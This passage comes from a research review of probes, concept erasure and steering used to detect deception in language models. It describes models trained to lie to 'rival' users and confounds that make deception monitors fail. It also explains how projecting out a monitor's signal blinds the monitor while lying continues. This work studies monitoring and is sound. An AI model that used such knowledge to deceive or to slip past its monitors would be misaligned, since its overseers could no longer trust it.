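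In the last row, every probe trained on other data, except one at the shallower layer, scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so these probes usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and conclude that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted compared with its representation of a false denial.

A confound might also explain the reversal. In this test, the model says whether it knows how to do something hazardous, so the lies are denials and the honest replies are admissions. A probe trained partly on fabrications might have learned to detect confident claims, and would then score an admission as more deceptive than a denial even if the representation of deception isn't inverted. Two other results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Training on omissions alone gave the best scores on these denials at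 both depths, and the reversal was much weaker in Gemma 2 27B, with scores between 0.35 and 0.54.

### One probe for many kinds of lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful use of erasers on truth so far. Ravfogel also led the original work on INLP. The paper argues that a model can have some truth directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one or a few. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and logistic probes on hidden states averaged over a response.

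The FLEED dataset covers fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly"), logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the other types. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or a name, so that no single word reveals the label.

A second dataset covers sycophantic lies. The model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then sees the same question from a supposed expert who states a different answer, and a switch to the expert's answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert states the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from honest answers. But labeling the switch a lie assumes that the model has not changed its mind.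 A person who hears a Stanford physics professor disagree might sincerely reconsider, and the model was more likely to switch when it had been unsure.

The "expectation-inverted" dataset places true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and it labels the *true* ones as lies because they violate what the user expects. This reverses the usual definition of a lie as a known falsehood, so a perfect probe for known falsehoods would score 0 on this dataset.

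Probes trained on any one FLEED type transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on FLEED. But a single probe trained on all the domains together, including earlier tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it.

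The joint probe is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks. Suppose truth changes only the first of two coordinates in one domain and only the second in another. A probe that adds the two coordinates classifies both domains perfectly, although they share no truth signal. Transfer to a domain that was not in the training data is better evidence. Probes transfer to held-out FLEED types but largely fail to transfer to sycophantic lies, on which probes trained on FLEED without the ethical statements scored 0.62.

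The corresponding score was 0.74 in the base version of the same model, before chat training. Other Llama models showed the same difference, but in the Qwen models the difference appeared only when the probes had stronger regularization. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The probe results show that the representations changed, but not that the change affected behaviour.

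They also explain which probes transfer to which domains. For probe weights w_A and w_B, and Σ the covariance matrix of the test data, they compute

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, and it can differ a lot from the ordinary cosine. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.001, the scores have a correlation of 0.95. Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, so it can explain why a probe failed to transfer but can't be used to predict failure on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

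### Stratified INLP

Ying and colleagues then modified INLP to find general and specific directions separately:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, project out its direction, and repeat. This gives the general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove directions that only these domains share.
3. Using what remains, run INLP on one domain at a time. This gives that domain's specific directions.
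4. Test each direction on its own domain and on all the others.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. Each specific direction was accurate on its own domain and mostly close to chance elsewhere.

The number of directions depends on when one stops. The main text describes removing 14 shared directions before looking for specific ones, but one appendix caption lists 22 and another 21. This matters less than for *Caught in the Act*, because Ying and colleagues do not treat the number as a measurement. They acknowledge in a footnote that INLP is not an ideal eraser and say they chose it because it produces many accurate, orthogonal directions.

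But even the existence of both kinds of direction is hard to establish this way, because stratified INLP can report both when the data contain only two unrelated domain-specific signals. In the two-coordinate case, the first step would find the direction (1, 1) and classify it as general. Projecting it out moves a true statement in the first domain from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and one in the second domain from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). No linear probe now works for both domains, but a probe trained on the first finds the direction (1, −1), which is perfect there and always wrong in the second, so stratified INLP would classify it as domain-specific.

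The real results differ somewhat from this, since most of the specific directions were near chance on other domains, not reversed. Some of them may also reflect quirks of the datasets. For example, Gemini might tend to make false fictional claims sound more specific than true ones. A probe could rely on that pattern in one domain and fail in the next, where the pattern is absent. Ying and colleagues mention spurious features from model-written data among their limitations.

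### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

To look for directions of intermediate generality, they used LEACE to erase one FLEED type, then retrained probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type performed at chance, as LEACE is designed to ensure, while probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own domains.

That second result requires only that the types' differences of means are not parallel. If truth shifts definitional statements by (1, 0) and empirical ones by (1, 0.2), erasing the first direction leaves a shift of 0.2 in the empirical statements. A new probe can still use this shift to separate true from false statements perfectly if the second coordinate varies little for other reasons. So the two kinds of truth could be almost identical and still appear separate. With about 1,200 statements and 8,192 dimensions, sampling noise alone could make the estimated directions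 differ. One could check this by splitting a single domain at random, estimating the truth direction on one half, erasing it from the other, and testing whether a new probe still works there.

The changes in transfer are more informative. After one type was erased, some remaining probes still transferred to certain domains but failed on others, and the pattern depended on which type was missing. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which each group of domains can share a subspace, with a penalty that favours using few subspaces. The fitted model assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This supports partial overlap rather than a single universal direction, although the model assumes that a probe's performance is roughly a sum of contributions from separate subspaces.

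### Steering along the recovered directions

Probing cannot show whether a model uses any of these directions, so Ying and colleagues also tried steering. They ran Stratified INLP again on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and took one general direction and 14 specific ones. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

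log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. The specific directions helped mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and minimal where it gave the wrong answer a higher one. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering, perhaps because the model uses specific directions and the general ones are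 combinations of them. They also note that the test favours the specific directions, most of which came from factual data.

Other steering results are mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, adding this direction did not make the model lie coherently, and subtracting it from lying runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. By contrast, *Truth Forest* (2023) steered a model with several orthogonal truth probes at once, and the share of truthful answers rose from 43% with one direction to 53% with three. Using more than three brought little further gain and moved the model's outputs further from the original.

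Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, counted directions by their effect on behaviour instead of by rounds of INLP. Their models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. The researchers trained sets of up to five orthogonal directions so that adding one to a false statement would produce "Yes", projecting it out of a true statement would produce "No", and neither would change replies to unrelated instructions much. They then tested random combinations of the directions in each set. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these combinations switched the answer every time, even with five directions. In the smallest Gemma model, the success rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

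An effect on behaviour is better evidence than a successful round of INLP that a direction matters, but it does not show that the direction represents truth. A direction that represented agreement would also pass both of Yu and colleagues' tests, since success means more "Yes" answers to false statements in one and fewer "Yes" answers to true statements in the other. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish the two explanations, because "Yes" would then be the correct answer to a false statement.

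### Random directions and nonlinear probes

Amnesic probing compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions, and researchers working on gender routinely trained nonlinear classifiers after erasure. None of the four main studies of truth and deception reports either test, and no published study seems to have run both for deception.

The random control would add little to the INLP counts. Removing 100 random directions from a hidden state with 5,120 dimensions removes about 2% of its squared length on average, which would barely change a retrained probe's accuracy. The control matters more for claims about behaviour. If erasing truth from five layers changes a model's answers, one needs to know how much damage an equally large edit unrelated to truth would do. The small steering effects also need to be compared with the effects of steering along random directions of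 the same length.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which covers a neighbouring topic, illustrates such a control. It compares projecting out the subspace it studies with projecting out a random one of the same rank at the same three layers. The paper notes that the comparison is not fully fair, because the chosen subspace carries a much larger share of the hidden state than a random one does. It also uses only one random subspace, so it cannot show how much the effect varies from one random subspace to another. A better control would use many random subspaces that each carry about as much of the hidden state as the one under study.

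*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) used 100 random directions and probes trained on shuffled labels as controls for reading deception, though not for erasing it. The scores from random directions varied widely because a few components dominated the averaged hidden states, and the strongest one tracked response length. In one model, the prompt alone shifted the trained probe's score as much as the deception label did. A deception probe may therefore score well partly because of differences in response length or prompt.

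In demographic work, tests with nonlinear probes are now standard. For example, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to produce a hidden state that is independent of gender or race but still allows another network to reconstruct the original when given the erased label. They prove that this removes the concept completely if both conditions hold exactly. Since training only approximates these conditions, they also test the result with nonlinear probes on real data.

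The closest equivalent for deception is Avitan and colleagues' experiment with sycophancy labels, where linear erasure alone defeated a neural probe. Assuming the same for deception in general would be risky, because whether a statement is honest can depend on both its truth and the situation. In Ying and colleagues' data, for example, a true statement counts as honest after an ordinary request and as a lie after an instruction to be dishonest. Suppose a model stores truth in one coordinate and the instruction in another, and that all four combinations are equally common. The four combinations then sit at the corners of a square, an arrangement that LEACE leaves unchanged and a small neural network can still classify.

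## What a deception probe measures (2025–2026)

A truth probe can score below chance on a deceptive model even when the truth is still easy to read from the model's hidden states, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The probe fails there because the truth and another label always agree in its training data, an extreme case of the correlated-label problem.

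### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

In the game, the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code for the reply, so a given bit does not always correspond to the same letter.

In one matched pair of trials, the system prompt gives the bit as 1, and the user asks for L if the value is 0 and K if it is 1. The two prompts differ only in the word "ally" or "rival":

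| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

A developer with only honest behaviour to learn from might train a truth probe on ally trials, where the true bit always equals the prescribed answer. Training on either label then produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more ally trials cannot reveal whether the probe detects the true bit or the prescribed answer. Kumar and colleagues' lemma concerned a probe that uses a correlated feature when a clean one would suffice. Here the labels do not even determine which feature is the clean one.

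On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Suppose the probe gives four rival trials the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and their true bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Of the four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, the probe ranks the 1 higher only once, so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answers are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and for these the probe gets the other three pairs right, an AUROC of 0.75. Every pair that counts against one label counts in favour of the other, so

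AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does internally.

### Training the probe on rivals too

To get a model that lies without an instruction to lie, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, with points for telling allies the truth and rivals a falsehood. In three separate runs, the model learned to lie on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then trained one probe on ally trials and another on a mixture of ally and rival trials, both with the true bit as the label. The table gives their AUROCs for truth on new rival trials, at the last layer:

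| Model | Lies to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

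The mixed-fitted probe shows that the true bit was still linearly readable. Its training labels required it to work for both kinds of user, so it is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign flipped. It also can't compute the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the bit depends on those two the way the class depended on the two coordinates of the four-point square, which no linear probe can solve. It must use something else, most likely a direct representation of the bit.

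In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe also works well in the earlier layers but collapses from about layer 24 of 42. Jayabahu compares this to Bürger and colleagues' two truth directions, with the user's role in place of negation. By their formula, a probe trained on allies would reverse on rivals once the hidden states encoded the prescribed answer more strongly than the truth. That could well happen near the output, where the model is about to answer.

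The last two rows show that aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. The models in those rows answered allies correctly but gave every rival the same answer, which was a lie about half the time because the bit was random. Probes fitted on allies still ranked the truth fairly well in these models.

The comparison between the two probes is not entirely fair, because the mixed-fitted probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples from rivals. A developer whose model has never been caught lying may have no such examples, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them. The results also omit the mixed-fitted probe's scores on new ally trials, so they do not confirm that it works for both kinds of user.

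A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe might be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model has to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P has 74 items and queue Q has 21, and the bit is 1 if P has fewer, so the bit is 0. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The probe can therefore read a fact that the model has computed. But none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably about a bit they had to infer, so this version does not reproduce the main result.

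The model also may not use the bit that the probe reads. Adding the mixed-fitted direction to the hidden states of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. These results come from a game with one-letter answers. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that perfect aliasing explains earlier failures of deception probes.

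### Frozen and refitted probes

Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B the instruction about rivals in 15 wordings, without changing the model's weights. Probes retrained on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that certain wordings make the model conceal the truth.

A single probe trained under one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 wordings. For one wording, a probe refitted to that wording scored 0.080 on the rival trials, while the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified new ally trials with 100% accuracy. When a researcher refits the probe for every condition, a change in the score can come from the hidden states or from the probe.

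Tests of concept erasure need to refit the probe, because an eraser has to defeat every probe that someone might train later. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary performed at chance while a newly trained attacker still found race. A deployed monitor has fixed weights, so its score without refitting is the one that matters in practice. However, a low score without refitting does not mean that the information is gone. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes from stated bits to inferred ones, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in a model where refitted probes reached 1.000.

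### The label records the instruction

Most deception probes learn from instruction pairs, where the label records which instruction the model received, and researchers hope that it also captures lying. In Jayabahu's game, if half the rival trials carry each instruction, the two labels agree at the rate

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of trials on which the model lies under each instruction. One Llama model lied on 11.8% of trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, which gives an agreement rate of 78.5%. Gemma obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and its data can't be used to separate "was told to lie" from "lied". More obedient models are therefore less informative. At an agreement rate of 99%, it takes about 2,500 trials to collect 25 on which the labels differ.

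Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe prevents the probe from using the truth of the statement to predict the label, but the label still matches the presence of the deceptive instruction exactly. A probe that had learned only to recognise such instructions would do well on tests where the prompt reveals the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Four of its five probes, trained on instruction pairs, scored above 0.95 on a test where honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. On role-play scenarios where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706. Model size may also matter, since the original probe scored 0.964 on these scenarios in Llama 3.3 70B.

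Natarajan and colleagues found that the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and they interpret this as evidence that instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%, the choice of layer 5.8%, and the choice of facts 4.5%. These shares depend partly on how widely they varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on the Gemma model. The result also shows only that the instructions matter, which would be equally true if the probes were reacting to something other than an intention to deceive that the instructions also changed.

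One of their examples suggests this happens. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The default probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its output tracks the prescribed answer, as with the ally-fitted probes in Jayabahu's game.

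More specific instructions seem to make probes somewhat more specific. On artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception, the probe trained for the matching kind beat the default probe on 12 but was among the three best probes on only 8.

The same problem affects research on whether models can tell when they are being tested. Two published results showed opposite trends in how this ability changes with model size, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reproduced both by changing only the prompts used to build the probe.

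### Representations that flip

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of models that had been told to lie. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B simple factual statements to label True or False, with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. The deceptive instruction lowered Gemma's accuracy on affirmative statements from 98% to 16%, but another model, Mistral 7B, was still right 92% of the time.

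Linear probes predicted the model's answer well under all three instructions, with the highest accuracy around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. The probes are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. A model that obeys the deceptive instruction answers "False" to exactly the true statements, so a probe for its answer is also a truth probe with the sign reversed. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, which hides any change of sign. A probe trained under one instruction and kept frozen for the others would reveal the change, as one did in Campbell and colleagues' experiment.

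Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. They stayed almost the same under truthful and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive one.

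These features might help detect instructed lying, but they may represent the instruction rather than the lie. Only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Comparing obedient and disobedient answers to that same prompt could separate the two, and Mistral would produce many such answers.

### Deception and role-play in four cells

Work on demographic bias offers a practical way to check for these problems: score the probe separately on each combination of the concept and the suspected confound. Suppose a developer tests a deception probe on 1,000 replies. Most of the lies come from role-play prompts and most of the honest replies from plain ones. This invented table gives the number of replies that the probe classifies correctly:

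| | Role-play prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 441 of 450 | 15 of 50 |
| Honest | 20 of 50 | 441 of 450 |

Overall accuracy is 91.7%, but accuracy in the two minority cells is 35%. The probe catches 98% of lies in role-play and 30% of lies after plain prompts, a true positive rate gap of 68 percentage points. If a probe trained without the correlation classified 90% of the examples in the minority cells correctly, Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score would be 0.61. In ordinary use, most prompts are plain. Among 10,000 plain replies with 10 lies, this probe would catch about three lies and flag about 200 honest replies.

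Published studies have tested both minority cells, though not together. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested honest answers in role-play. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which acted as either a helpful assistant or one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the truth of an answer in these data can be determined from the system prompt alone, they also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's prompt, so that true and false answers appeared in the same context.

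They also built tests for particular confounds. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | All answers after the character's prompt | Correct answers break an instruction |
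|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes did well only when the prompt revealed the answer. The next two also worked on role-play, but they almost always ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't. Truthful answers usually also follow instructions, and most training data contain no cases where the two differ. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies use a similar conflict.

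Whether a probe should flag the flat-earther depends on the probe's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Someone looking for strategic deception might prefer a probe that doesn't flag a model for staying in character.

The other minority cell contains lies told without an instruction to deceive, which are the kind a monitor most needs to catch. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) splits a detector's results by whether the researchers had added such an instruction. The detector's AUROC for separating deceptive from truthful replies was between 0.90 and 1.00 with the instruction, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 without it.

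Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, covered all four combinations of a related pair of properties: whether a model's answer is correct, and whether the model judges it correct when asked afterwards. The two usually agree, so a correctness probe could be detecting either. Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help distinguish them. On maths problems and questions about film actors, the usual difference-of-means direction mostly ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. Even a direction trained only on correctness labels followed the model's own judgement in all eight tests across domains.

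A probe that tracks the model's own judgement rather than correctness fails at checking facts, but it may be useful for detecting lies, because the model's judgement is closer to belief than correctness is. Lu used models of at most 14 billion parameters and kept only confident judgements, so the pattern may not hold for uncertain answers.

### Mixing the training data

The most direct remedy is to include the minority cells in the training data. The last probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table was trained on the same kinds of data as the one above it, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, each followed by a right or wrong answer. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they designed the data to break that correlation. Its 0.976 on role-play is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

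Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the same idea to their training set of 163,016 transcripts. In one family of examples, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The set contains all four combinations of an honest or deceptive answer with an honest or deceptive reply, so the probe cannot rely on the word "No". They also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages, and mixed text that a model wrote itself with text from elsewhere.

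They then tested two fine-tuned models that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. Their nonlinear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The wording cannot explain the separation, though the two models also differ in their fine-tuning.

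Mixing the data breaks only the correlations that someone has thought of. Cooney and colleagues also trained their "Did you lie?" probe on models that either confessed or doubled down after lying, so that the reply did not reveal the label. The probe still failed von Klinski and colleagues' role-play test. In Gemma 4 31B, it scored 0.171 on role-play despite being nearly perfect on all three of their tests for particular confounds, so there must be at least one other confound that they have not identified.

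### Choosing a subspace

Another remedy is to limit which directions the probe may use, without changing the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They took the first 100 principal components of the training data, the directions along which it varies most. They then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved performance on the new scenario.

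The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the scenario. Although the probe's weights still came only from role-play, it scored nearly as well as a probe trained on the new scenario:

| Components the probe may use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All of the hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Best components found by search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

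A few components therefore carried most of the signal that transferred. The original probe gave its largest weights to other components, and a probe limited to those other components transferred no better than the original.

The search needs labelled lies from the new scenario, so it shows what is possible but is not a usable method. For the last row, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The language model described how the two sets differed and rated how well that difference should carry over to other settings. This closed 78% of the gap to the search on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one training dataset.

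*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) chooses the subspace differently, by having a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaging the hidden states for each character, and using the main directions along which these averages differ. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried this in Llama 3.3 70B in *The Geometry of Lies*. A probe limited to the top three directions had an average AUROC of 0.639 on other datasets, compared with 0.732 for an unrestricted probe. The simple difference between deceptive and honest characters, used without training a probe, did better than both, at 0.832. Restricting a probe helps only if the subspace leaves out the confounds, and characters who lie also speak differently from those who do not.

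### Erasing the confound

Concept erasure suggests a third remedy, which is to remove the confound from the hidden states while keeping the deception signal. CCS did this in 2022 by subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" states. Research on demographic bias shows why it matters what gets removed.

Suppose the hidden state for each of the 1,000 replies in the four-cell table has two coordinates. The first is 1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones, and the second is 1 for role-play and −1 for plain prompts. The difference between the role-play and plain means is (1.6, 2), because most role-play replies are also deceptive. Projecting out this direction guards the role-play label, but it also shrinks the distance between the two largest groups, deceptive role-play and honest plain replies, from 2.83 to 0.31. With a little noise, a probe would confuse them. He and colleagues' chest X-rays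 showed the same effect, with detection getting worse mainly in patients who had both the disease and the tube.

Among honest replies, the difference between role-play and plain prompts is (0, 2). Projecting out this difference removes the role-play coordinate and leaves the deception coordinate unchanged. This method needs honest replies to both kinds of prompt but, unlike mixed training, no labelled lies. It assumes that role-play shifts the hidden states in the same way whether or not the model lies. It cannot fix a probe trained only on Jayabahu's ally trials, where erasing the prescribed answer would also erase the truth.

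Al Zami and colleagues ran the closest published test on deception, using the part of Liars' Bench in which models deny hazardous knowledge. Earlier probes had often scored far below chance on it. In Llama's replies, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most honest replies admit to it, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any hidden states. One of their detectors, built from characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest admissions. This supports the suspicion that probes on this test detect denials rather than lies.

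They then built a direction for knowledge itself. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the two means. For the wording, they took the difference between written-in denials and written-in admissions. They projected this wording direction out of the detector's weights, which gives the same scores as projecting it out of every hidden state. The results on Llama were:

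| Test replies | Knowledge direction | With the wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 0.865 | 0.349 |
| Only "I do not know the answer." | 0.793 | 0.792 |

Erasing the wording barely reduced the detector's performance among replies with identical wording, so the detector kept a signal that did not depend on the words. Across all replies, its apparently good performance disappeared. But wording is not purely a confound here, because a lie in this test requires both that the model knows the answer and that it denies knowing it. Erasing the wording removed the information about the denial. A detector of knowledge alone should not score a lie higher than an honest admission, since the model knows the answer in both cases.

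The remaining signal is also modest. Random directions reached 0.733 on the identical replies, and an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs did about as well as the knowledge direction. The lies and honest denials are still replies to different questions, so the detector's score may partly reflect topic. The knowledge direction also beat random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

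No published study seems to have erased role-play or obedience from hidden states, retrained a deception probe and reported its accuracy on all four combinations of true or false answers and role-play or plain prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset would be a good place to start. It contains true and false answers after the same role-play prompts and true answers after plain prompts, so it lacks only false answers after plain prompts.

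## Removing deception versus monitoring it (2025–2026)

Erasing a confound is meant to improve a deception probe. Erasing deception itself is harder to do and to check. Erasure succeeds only if every classifier in the specified class fails to detect deception, whereas monitoring needs only one classifier that works, provided its developers can find it and it keeps working on new data. Extra traces of a concept should therefore help monitoring, even though they make erasure harder.

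Combining traces of deception helps more when they fail independently. Suppose three traces each reveal 60% of lies, at thresholds that flag 1% of honest answers. If they fail independently, together they will reveal 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, of lies and flag about 3% of honest answers. If all three are copies of the same signal, they will still reveal only 60% of lies. The hundred orthogonal truth directions in the discussion of Roger's post were copies in this sense, so a single projection disabled them all.

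If a probe still finds gender after erasure, the eraser has failed, but a negative result does not prove that it worked. An answer that passes a deception monitor may likewise still be a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, at its corrected rates, detects 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. If 10% of the answers under review are lies, an unflagged answer has a 2.9% chance of being one. But if the lies are of a kind that the probe detects only 5% of the time, that chance is 9.6%, barely below the original 10%. Measuring the detection rate for a kind of lie requires examples of it.

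### What erasing deception could mean

"Erasing deception" could refer to the model's intention to deceive, its representation of the truth, or just the signal that a monitor reads. An invented model with three numbers in its hidden state shows how different these are:

- t is +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No".
- i is +1 if lying would pay and −1 if it would not.
- s is +1 when the model is about to lie and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it.

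The model answers "Yes" when −t·i is positive and "No" when it is negative, so it lies exactly when lying would benefit it. A monitor reads s and detects every lie.

Projecting out s disables the monitor, and the model lies as often as before. Projecting out t leaves the model unable to distinguish "Yes" from "No", so it can neither lie nor tell the truth. Projecting out i comes closest to removing the intention, since the model can no longer detect when lying would be advantageous. But i is then always 0, a value that never occurred in training. The model becomes honest if the later layers treat 0 like −1, and lies all the time if they treat it like +1. Only a test of the model's behaviour can show which happened.

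Evidence from real models suggests that erasing truth produces wrong answers. Yu and colleagues projected their trained truth directions out of the hidden states at every layer and every token. Removing a single direction changed the answer from correct to incorrect for at least 98.6% of true statements in each of the five models they tested. They had trained the directions to have this effect, so removing other truth directions may not do the same. A model that answered "No" to everything would also get a perfect score on this test, so the models may have lost the ability to tell true statements from false ones rather than started lying.

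The results with several directions complicate the claim that redundancy makes removal harder. Projecting out one random combination of five orthogonal directions leaves four dimensions of the set untouched. Doing so still switched at least 97% of answers in the three larger models, but far fewer in the two smaller ones. A model's behaviour can therefore change even when other truth directions remain for probes to detect.

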